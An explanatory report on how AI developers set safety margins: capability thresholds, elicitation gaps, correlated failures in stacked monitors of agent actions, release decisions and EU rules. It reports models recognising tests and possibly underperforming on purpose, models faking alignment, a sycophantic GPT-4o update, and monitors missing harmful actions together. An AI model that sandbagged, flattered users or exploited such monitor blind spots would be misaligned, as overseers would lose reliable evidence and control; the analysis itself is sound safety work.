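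Google's biological tests show how hard it is to follow a buffer from outside. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The later Gemini 3 Pro did not, although Google DeepMind found that it did notably better than Deep Think on a DNA-cloning benchmark and about the same on a virology benchmark. The company had revised its framework between the two models, and it describes the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm. The old threshold may have been too cautious, but someone who sees only the alert results can't tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the threshold.

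Comparing buffers between companies is harder still, because the companies define the thresholds they measure from differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's level depends on how much additional harm people would do with the model. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's level and remain below Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026, though it still runs cyber tests.

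### When a developer cannot rule it out

Developers have increasingly applied stronger safeguards to models when they could not rule out dangerous capabilities. This precautionary classification works much like the upper-end rule, since developers treat a model as dangerous until evidence shows otherwise.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included stronger protection against theft of the model and measures to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards. It said it had been able to rule this out for its earlier models but could not for Claude Opus 4.

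In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it made a similar decision about cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. By mid-2026, several developers reported that their tests could no longer rule out high levels of biological or cyber risk.

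On 30 September 2026, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

A precautionary classification can turn out to be unnecessary. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons such as biological ones, but further analysis showed that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then stayed below even the alert threshold, yet the company kept safeguards in place as a precaution. This may have been reasonable, since the next model could well be more dangerous and safeguards take time to build. But the safeguards remained after the doubt that prompted them had been resolved, and they can wrongly block users.

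The size of this margin depends on how likely testers think it is that a model has the dangerous capability. If they put the chance at 30%, treating the capability as certain multiplies the expected risk by 3.3, and if they put it at 3%, by 33. A label such as "High" or "cannot rule out" covers both cases, so the monitoring team and the release committee may never learn which applies, and may add a further margin for doubt that the label already covers. Reporting the probability alongside the label would take almost no extra effort.

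### Why raw results run low

The margins described so far add caution, but evaluations also have a strong bias towards underestimating what a model can do. Completing a dangerous task proves that the model can do it, while failing proves only that these testers, with these tools and this much time, did not get it to succeed. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore a lower limit on the worst that the model can do.

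After release, outsiders may try harder than testers did to draw out a model's hidden capabilities. Tests can also miss ordinary problems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company's evaluations had not caught this, and it withdrew the update within days. The problem was a fault in the model's behaviour, not a hidden capability, but the evaluations missed it for the same reason they can miss hidden capabilities, which is that testers were not looking for it.

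Models can also recognise tests. In 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence about its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). A model that recognises a capability test might deliberately do badly. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

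Tests tend to understate what a model can do on a task, but the task may overstate the danger. Google DeepMind notes that the knowledge in its multiple-choice questions is necessary for causing harm but not sufficient. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory skill, which such questions don't measure. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save trained people time on chemical and biological tasks, but that it gave less trained people little help and sometimes set them back. The understatement from weak elicitation and the overstatement from quiz questions can partly cancel out, but evaluators shouldn't assume they are the same size.

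### Separating the correction from the caution

If testers know that their results run low, raising the estimate to its expected value corrects an error, and only raising it further adds caution. Outsiders currently can't tell how much of an adjustment is correction and how much is caution. Google DeepMind says its decisions include a safety margin for several sources of uncertainty, including the limits of its threat modelling and of its evaluations, so a single allowance covers them all. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. But all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, and they note that without such a definition, a company may be unable to show that its thresholds are well calibrated.

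A company could separate the two parts by recording, for each model, the score its testers got before release and the best score anyone got with the same model over the following months. It could also give a second team a much larger budget and compare the results. The average difference is the elicitation gap, and adding it to a new score is a correction.

In the imaginary test with a critical level of 60 points, models gain about 12 points between assessments. Suppose the records also show that outsiders get 10 points more than the company's testers on average. An alert at 38 points would then have no margin, even though it looks generous, because all 22 points between it and the critical level correct for these two expected differences.

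The company then decides it wants to be 95% sure of getting a warning in time. Suppose that, at their 95th percentiles, progress exceeds its average by 6 points and the elicitation gap exceeds its average by 8. If the two errors are independent and roughly follow bell curves, the company needs the square root of 6² + 8², or 10 points of caution, rather than the 14 it would get by adding them. The buffer should then be 32 points, so the alert should go off at 28. If the errors tend to occur together, for example because a new technique speeds up progress and also helps outsiders get more from existing models, the caution needed rises towards 14 points.

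Suppose the testers improve, and the average elicitation gap falls from 10 points to 3. If the spread of the errors stays the same, the alert can move up to 35. A company that leaves it at 28 has added 7 points of caution without choosing to. If outsiders instead find a new way to get more out of models and the gap widens to 20 points, the same alert at 28 has no caution left, although the company's documents would still describe a 32-point buffer.

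The other margins can also be split into correction and caution. For repeated attempts, allowing for as many tries as a real attacker could make and check is correction, and allowing for more is caution. The statistical margin shrinks as the number of trials grows, so a company can weigh the price of more trials against the drawbacks of acting on the upper end of a wide interval.

Past gaps between measured and actual ability are a poor guide to a model that deliberately hides what it can do, because its gap could be far larger. Testers can check for hidden ability by briefly retraining the model on the task or slightly altering its internal weights. If the score jumps, the model probably already had the ability. If it does not, the model may still be hiding something, and how much margin to allow for that remains a matter of judgement.

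## Monitors and why their failures coincide

Once a company decides that a model may be dangerous, it relies heavily on monitors to catch harmful use. A single monitor might miss one in ten harmful cases, so companies stack several. Typically, one frontier AI agent now watches another, alongside traditional security monitoring, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The stack's safety depends on how often its monitors miss the same cases, which can't be worked out from their individual miss rates.

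### How misses and false alarms combine

A harmful case gets through only if every monitor misses it. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is the product of the single miss rates. A harmless case is stopped if any monitor objects. If the false alarms are independent and the monitors have false-alarm rates f₁, f₂ and so on, the stack stops this share of harmless cases:

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ).

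Suppose five monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and stop 2% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, 1 harmful case in 100,000 gets past all five, and together they stop 9.6% of harmless cases. The team behind each monitor then tightens its threshold as a precaution, which halves the monitor's miss rate to 5% and doubles its false-alarm rate to 4%. The joint miss rate falls 32-fold, to about 1 in 3.2 million, while the share of harmless cases stopped nearly doubles, to 18.5%. Assuming independence, the change looks worthwhile even if false alarms do substantial harm.

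Unless the monitors' errors are known to be independent, their individual error rates only set limits on the combined rates. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smallest single miss rate, because a case that gets past every monitor also gets past the best one. It can be zero if no case gets past them all. The combined false-alarm rate is at least the largest single rate and at most the sum of the rates.

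If the five monitors all miss exactly the same cases, tightening them cuts the joint miss rate from 10% to 5%. This is a factor of 2, rather than the factor of 32 expected from multiplying their separate miss rates. False alarms can still reach 18.5%, since monitors that miss the same harmful cases may wrongly stop different harmless ones. The company would then have the false alarms from all five margins while reducing misses only as much as one margin would.

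### A test on 1,119 actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real monitors fail together. The monitors check each action an AI agent is about to take, such as running a command that deletes a database, and decide whether to allow it. Yang used 1,119 actions from three collections, of which 560 were labeled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow, and 180 as actions that called for a warning. Yang left the warning group out of both the miss rates and the false-alarm rates.

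Five monitors assessed every action. One was a rule layer, which compared the action's text with 174 patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges, three of them Anthropic's Claude models and the fourth OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the monitors, so the results apply to this mix of cases and provide little evidence about how the monitors would handle a determined attacker.

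The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% (7 actions) did. But with two judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% (29 actions) got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

One judge missed 59 harmful actions. The rule layer missed 7 of those 59, or 12%, which is close to its miss rate on harmful actions in general. The other judge caught almost 90% of harmful actions when tested alone, but it missed 29 of the 59, or 49%, nearly five times its usual miss rate.

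These counts are small, but sampling error doesn't explain the gap. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from 0.5% to 2.6% for the rule layer and judge, and from 3.5% to about 7% for the two judges.

There is less support for the claim that the rule layer and the judges are independent. Yang set a standard for establishing independence before re-collecting most of the judges' verdicts, and none of the four pairs of rule layer and judge met it. Yang found no connection, but there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate one.

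### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning the number of independent layers that would produce the same result. Let P be the observed joint miss rate and g the geometric mean of the single miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). A stack of n independent layers that each miss a share g would let through gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to P and solving for n gives

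n = ln P ÷ ln g.

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so n is 1.32, which means that together they are worth about one and a third independent layers. For the rule layer and the judge, n is 2.06, slightly better than two independent layers, which can happen by chance.

The second monitor adds nothing if it misses every case that the better one misses. In that situation, n is 1 when the two miss rates are equal and higher when they differ. Because this floor varies, Yang reports it beside each result. When one monitor is very weak, the floor is so close to 2 that n is almost no evidence of independence.

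The monitors could also answer "review", which passes the action to a human. Yang calculates everything twice, once counting a review as a catch and once, more strictly, as a miss.

| Stack | Equivalent layers if a review counts as a catch | If it counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three judges from one company | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
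| Rule layer and any one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

On the strict count, four judges are worth less than the rule layer and any single judge. Using judges from different companies did not help much either. Yang added a model from DeepSeek, and it failed together with the other judges about as much as the three Claude models did with one another.

Changing how "review" answers are counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is right only if someone downstream reviews those actions and decides correctly, so a company that quotes it without employing such a person is counting a safety layer it doesn't have.

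The gap between rules and judges may be narrower on other data. All three collections came from the project that built the rule layer, and its developers had tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after seeing another. When Yang ran the rule layer and the Claude models on risky code snippets from a different team, every monitor missed most of the snippets. The misses of pairs that included the rule layer were about halfway between independence and complete overlap, while those of paired judges were still much closer to complete overlap.

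### A good monitor may add nothing

Developers usually test monitors one at a time, so it is natural to add the one with the lowest miss rate. Yang checked whether this works by adding a monitor to a set of three judges and counting the harmful actions that only the new monitor caught. Yang did this for all four possible sets of three judges out of four and summed the counts.

| Added monitor | Miss rate alone | New catches |
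|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud computing | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A crude list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

These figures use the strict count. The rule layer and the fourth judge have almost the same miss rate, but the rule layer adds four times as many catches.

The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the stack as a whole. In the collection where they helped most, all four judges already caught every action that the new rules caught. A team could truthfully report the rule layer's lower miss rate, but anyone who multiplied that rate into an estimate for the stack would wrongly conclude that the stack now missed a fifth fewer actions.

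Independence isn't enough if the layer itself misses too many harmful actions. The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of the collections but 52.9% in the third, which dealt with cloud services and similar systems that its rules did not target. An independent layer with that miss rate still lets through about half of what its partner misses. On the strict count, stacks of the rule layer and a judge beat stacks of two judges in all 12 comparisons on one collection, but in only 1 of 12 on the third.

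### Doubling every miss rate

Suppose an analyst distrusts the measured miss rates and doubles each one before multiplying them together. Yang's figures show how this margin would have worked for three stacks, with reviews counted as catches.

| Stack | Single miss rates | Product | Product after doubling | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 1.3% |
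| Two judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Three judges | 10.5%, 10.5%, 17.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 4.6% |

Doubling the estimate adds far too large a margin for the rule layer and judge, where the result is over four times the observed rate. The margin is too small for the two judges, where the doubled estimate is still below the observed rate.

A company that accepts any stack letting through at most 5% of harmful actions could therefore choose the wrong one. Using the doubled estimates, it would approve the two judges, which actually let through 5.2%, and reject the rule layer and judge, which let through 1.3%. Without the margin, it would at least have approved both.

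A larger margin doesn't fix this. To match the observed rates, the analyst would have to multiply each miss rate by 2.2 for the two judges, by 2.9 for the three judges, and by 0.94 for the rule layer and judge. Tripling every rate would cover all three stacks (only just, for the three judges), but it would give the rule layer and judge a combined miss rate of 12.7%, which is impossible because together they can't miss more than the 10.5% that the judge misses alone.

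The shortfall also grows as monitors are added. Adding the third judge cut the doubled estimate from 4.4% to 1.5%, but the observed rate fell only from 5.2% to 4.6%, because that judge caught just 3 of the 29 actions the other two had missed. As long as the doubled miss rates stay well below 100%, each further layer shrinks their product, even if it catches nothing new. With enough similar monitors, an analyst who doubles every miss rate can therefore still underestimate the combined rate by an arbitrarily large factor.

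The margin is on the wrong quantity. Doubling a miss rate allows for an error in that rate, but Yang's single rates were correct for these actions, and the error came from multiplying them. (Errors in the estimates can also be correlated, which is a separate problem.) A company that tests the whole stack on the same cases can put its margin directly on the joint miss rate, for instance by using the upper end of the interval, which is about 7% for the two judges and 2.6% for the rule layer and judge.

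### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two monitors can fail together even if neither affects the other. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy and each monitor misses 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each monitor misses 60% of those. Each monitor then misses 10.5% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 0.25% of the easy cases and 36% of the hard ones, or 3.8% of all cases. Multiplying the overall rates, which assumes the misses are independent across all cases, gives 1.1%.

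Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes this as a formula for a system that produces software flaws and another that checks for them, and the same formula works for two monitors. Let b(x) and t(x) be the chances that each monitor misses case x. Then

joint miss rate = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one monitor tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 2.7 percentage points, which accounts for most of the joint misses, and multiplying the two monitors' miss rates leaves it out.

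The idea comes from research on software reliability. Engineers once hoped to make programs very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that separately written versions would still fail together, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Knight and Leveson then tested 27 independently written programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller showed that if the teams have to use different methods, the covariance between failures can be negative, so the versions can fail together less often than independent ones would.

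Ghanem argues that language models make the problem worse, because models trained on similar data also share assumptions about what looks normal. Using a second vendor's model changes some causes of error, such as the safety training, but both vendors have probably trained on much of the same public text. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors are becoming more correlated as the models become more capable. If that continues, two future judges could have lower miss rates than today's and still be worth fewer equivalent layers.

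Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee an independent check, because a reviewer who reads the monitor's verdict before forming a view is likely to repeat some of its mistakes.

It is hard to establish how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. Yang scored the difficulty of each action by how many other monitors missed it, and attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on which monitors supplied the score and how reviews were counted. The rest may come from shared blind spots or difficulty the score failed to capture.

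### Common causes and the beta factor

In other industries, a common-cause failure happens when several components fail together because of something they share. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause, the basic reason for a failure, from the coupling factor, whatever exposes several components to that cause. For example, two pressure sensors might miss a dangerous rise in pressure because someone calibrated both wrongly. The bad calibration is the root cause, and using the same person or procedure for both is the coupling factor. Components can also share a design, software, a location or a maintenance crew.

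Improving each component reduces both independent and shared failures. Separating the components, or making them different from one another, reduces only shared failures, but those are what limit a redundant system's reliability.

The most widely used way to quantify it is the beta factor, which the engineer Fleming introduced in 1975. (It is unrelated to the reliability index, which engineers also write as β.) The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the model, a component's failure rate λ is the sum of an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ, and a shared failure takes out every component in the group.

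For monitors that each miss a share p of harmful cases, a simple version of the model gives

joint miss rate ≈ ((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp.

Suppose p is 1% and β is 5%. Multiplying the miss rates predicts that two monitors would both miss 0.01%. The model gives 0.059%, nearly six times as much, and most of it comes from the shared part. With a third monitor, multiplication predicts another hundredfold improvement, but the model's figure only falls to 0.050%, and adding more monitors can't bring it below βp.

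With three monitors, doubling p to be conservative multiplies the product by 8 but the model's figure by only 2, because the model's dominant term is proportional to p. So once common causes dominate, conservative miss rates hardly compound, and the margin on β matters most.

The beta factor is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). Typical values are about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher if the components share their environment, design or maintenance. Fitting the formula to Yang's two judges gives a β of about 46%. The comparison is rough because industrial values describe equipment that breaks down over time, while Yang's describe wrong verdicts on a fixed set of cases. Still, a developer who used an industrial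 value of 10% would estimate the judges' joint miss rate at 1.9%, little more than a third of the rate Yang observed.

Industrial engineers often have too few shared failures to estimate β from data, so they may use a checklist. The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity and training. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and parts such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary. One question asks whether the components are conservatively rated, for example by a factor of 2 or more. An analyst who also assumes a lower failure rate because of that rating counts the same safety factor twice.

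The estimate can also be too high. A report from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, warns that uncertainties in modelling common causes can lead to an overestimate large enough to affect decisions. If an analyst assumes high miss rates and then also picks a high β to be safe, the conservative margins compound again.

### Shared failures among alignment techniques

Developers also try to train models not to attempt harmful things, and they can combine several techniques in the hope that one works where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions.

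If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion when the failures are independent and 1 in 10 when they are perfectly correlated. Doubling each technique's failure chance as a margin raises the independent estimate about a thousandfold, to 1 in 10 million, which is still about a millionth of the 1 in 10 chance under perfect correlation.

Dung and Mai then compare seven real or proposed techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap and fit easily into the way companies now train models:

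- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback has another model do the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a more capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor.

By their analysis, the same five conditions threaten all three techniques. Capabilities might become extreme or jump suddenly. A model might learn early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims. Further training on a narrow task might cause bad behaviour across many unrelated tasks. Judging an answer might be about as hard as producing it. And a model might behave well in training but apply the wrong lesson in new situations. Using all three techniques together therefore gives much less protection than three independent techniques would.

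Other pairs of techniques share fewer weaknesses. One such pair is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Of the seven conditions, only the wrong lesson, the last of those five, clearly threatens both. It threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals, but it would be expensive and probably less capable. Companies under competitive pressure have a reason to choose the cheap techniques, which also share the most weaknesses.

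Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it provides much weaker evidence than Yang's. They reason about which conditions could defeat each technique but don't measure how often any technique fails. Two techniques that share a weakness might still fail on different occasions, and the comparison counts seven conditions equally even though some are much more likely than others. The analysis can help identify possible coupling factors, but it can't supply a value for β.

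### Miss rates go out of date

A measured miss rate applies to a particular monitor watching a particular model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models before release. An AI agent is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. The paper finds that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

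OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar view of one important source of evidence, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Its researchers studied how well models solve problems without writing their reasoning, and how far models can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable.

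Last year's miss rate may well be too low for this year's model, so it is not a conservative estimate. If the true rate has doubled, doubling the old figure only corrects for the change and adds no caution. A change in the model can also be a common cause of failure, because three monitors that all read the same written reasoning will all get worse at once if it becomes less informative.

The monitors also change. Yang collected some of the judges' verdicts more than once and found that one version of a Claude tier missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions, while another missed 95. Doubling the first version's miss rate as a margin would not have covered the difference. Another Claude model missed 48 in one collection and 72 in a later one under different conditions, even though the recorded version was the same. In the main collection, the service answered 50 of one judge's 112 batches with a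 different version from the one Yang had requested, and 36 of those substitutions appeared only in a log of which model had answered. A company that doesn't keep such a log may be relying on a miss rate measured on a version it no longer runs.

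## Margins in release decisions

A release committee uses the evaluation results and the evidence about safeguards to estimate how much danger would remain, then compares that estimate with the most danger it will accept. Some checks come earlier, during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra, which had crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

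The figures that reach a committee may already contain margins. Testers may have reported the worrying end of a wide interval, and the monitoring team may have doubled its estimated miss rates. The committee can then raise the risk estimate again, or set its limit below the level it would tolerate. Halving the limit has the same effect on the decision as doubling the estimate. If one person halves the limit and a colleague doubles the estimate, the company has a fourfold margin, but anyone who reads the risk estimate will see only a factor of two.

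### What Measure 4.1 requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain how they use these tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The safety margin must be "appropriate" and allow for changes in the source of the risk, errors in the assessment and failures of the safeguards. Companies can use the accuracy of similar past assessments to judge how large the assessment errors might be.

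The measure does not specify how large the margin should be or how to combine the three uncertainties. Signatories may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate", which cannot be multiplied by a numerical safety factor. On a verbal scale, the smallest possible margin is one level, and the caution this adds depends on where the signatory set the boundaries between levels.

Companies could also count future progress twice under the code. Measure 4.1 includes later capability gains in the margin. Under Measure 4.2, signatories must also act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. A committee that adds a margin for next year's improvements, and then forecasts next year's risk from the raised figure, counts the same improvements twice. The chapter's opening principles allow signatories not to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, but they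 contain no similar provision for repeated margins.

Companies have to describe their margins to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, when they justify a release. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's obligations on these models since August 2026. According to the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory can't assume any margin it calls appropriate will be enough. The chairs who led the drafting urged the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply. The reports it receives would be a good basis for guidance on margins, since they should show how different companies handle the same three doubts.

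### One margin or three

Suppose a company's best estimate is that a model, with its safeguards, has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. The company will accept up to 10 in 100,000. Each of the three doubts in Measure 4.1 could mean the true risk is higher than the best estimate, by a factor of 3 at the 95th percentile. The errors are independent and lognormal.

| How the committee sets its margin | Multiplier | Risk per 100,000 | Decision |
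|---|---|---|---|
| It covers only the largest single doubt | 3 | 3 | Release |
| It sets one margin for the total, at the 95th percentile | 6.7 | 6.7 | Release |
| It sets three separate margins and multiplies them | 27 | 27 | Hold back |

The multiplier of 6.7 comes from combining the three margins by the World Health Organization's method, which lets independent errors partly cancel. It is the right multiplier if the company wants to be 95% sure it has not underestimated the total. Multiplying the three margins together instead puts the estimate at about the 99.8th percentile. Measure 4.1 doesn't clearly rule out any of these approaches, although they lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

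The decision to release under the single margin depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the correlation between each pair of errors is above about 0.23, the 95th percentile of the total exceeds 10 in 100,000 and the company should hold the model back. A correlation of that size is plausible, because a new technique that gets more out of a model after release may also help attackers get past its safeguards.

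Suppose the errors are independent, but the testers were worried about weak elicitation and tripled their estimate before sending it to the committee. The committee receives a figure of 3 in 100,000 with no explanation of how the testers reached it. It applies its usual multiplier of 6.7, gets about 20 in 100,000, and holds back a model it would otherwise have released.

Even if the committee notices the overlap and removes elicitation from its own margin, the multiplier for the other two doubts is 4.7, and 3 × 4.7 is about 14, which is still above the limit. The testers have already taken the full 95th percentile for their doubt, so it can no longer partly cancel against the others. To get back to 6.7, the committee needs the testers' best estimate and the range around it. Teams should therefore send both to the gate, where the committee can add one margin for the total.

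### How companies argue that their safeguards suffice

Few companies publish anything close to the numbers this calculation needs. Their frameworks usually pair a level of danger with a level of protection, so that a model which reaches the first must have safeguards that reach the second. Stelling and colleagues checked whether the twelve companies they assessed had shown that these pairs keep the remaining risk within tolerance. None had justified this in advance. None had set a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse either, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.)

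Google DeepMind came closest to justifying its pairs, scoring 50%, because it gave reasons linking its security levels to particular threats. OpenAI and Meta each scored 25%, and six of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI was clearest about what its safeguards should achieve. They should resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use and restrict some access to vetted users. Meta wrote that it would reduce risk to "moderate" levels but did not define the term.

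Some companies defined severe harm numerically without saying how likely it would have to be before they held a model back. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A margin is the distance from a limit, so nobody can tell how large it is when the limit doesn't include a probability.

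Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written in 2025, not how well they carried it out, and some of the documents have since changed. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 replaced earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A risk report can inform a release decision, but unlike a commitment to pause, it doesn't settle in advance what the company will do if the risk is too high.

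### Comparing a model with what is already available

Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Stelling and colleagues found marginal-risk clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had released similar capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Meta's commitment to stop development applied only to models that would "uniquely enable" a threat.

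This comparison is reasonable because holding back a model prevents little harm if anyone can download another that gives the same dangerous help. The European Commission uses the same reasoning for security in the code of practice, which exempts a company from the commitment to protect a model against theft if a more capable model is already free to download.

An overstated baseline makes a new model look safer than it is, because the comparison subtracts the baseline from the new model's result. Suppose 12% of novices complete a dangerous task with a new model, even with its safeguards on. With a rival's model, 11% would succeed if the safeguards were removed, but only 5% succeed in practice because the safeguards block most of their requests. A company that uses 11% as the baseline concludes that its model adds 1 percentage point, when it adds 7 over the correct baseline of 5%. Careful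 testers could easily make this mistake, because removing the safeguards is the right way to measure what their own model can do.

Small increases in risk also accumulate. Suppose 4% of novices succeed at first, and each company accepts a rise of up to 3 percentage points over the best model already available. Five companies then release models in turn, each adding 2 points. Every release passes, and the success rate reaches 14%. Comparing each release with the original 4% would have stopped the increase at the second release. So would a limit on total risk, if the companies counted one another's models.

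### When the margin is the model's own weakness

Anthropic publishes risk reports that combine its evidence into an overall rating. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of catastrophe from the company's models acting against people's intentions at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

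Three of the eight main claims behind that rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show how the margins combine. The company considers it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it somewhat likely that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

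Readers can attach very different numbers to these words. One reader might take them to mean a 10% chance of strong covert capabilities, a 1% chance of hidden misalignment and a 30% chance that the safeguards fail, which multiply to 0.03%. Another might choose 30%, 10% and 50%, which multiply to 1.5%, fifty times as much. Multiplying may also be wrong, since a model that was good at acting covertly would be better at hiding its misalignment and at getting past safeguards.

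METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing evidence that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

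The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. But the review separates the question of whether the risk is low now from the question of which layer is keeping it low, and a release committee can easily confuse the two.

Suppose two companies each estimate the risk of catastrophe from a model at 1 in 10,000, by multiplying three independent chances.

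| | Model is capable enough | Model is misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once a model is certainly capable enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Company B | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |

Company A relies mostly on its model being too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it loses that protection as soon as its research succeeds. Doubling its figures for misalignment and safeguard failure doesn't help much, because that raises today's estimate only to 4 in 10,000, which is still 25 times lower than the risk from a capable model.

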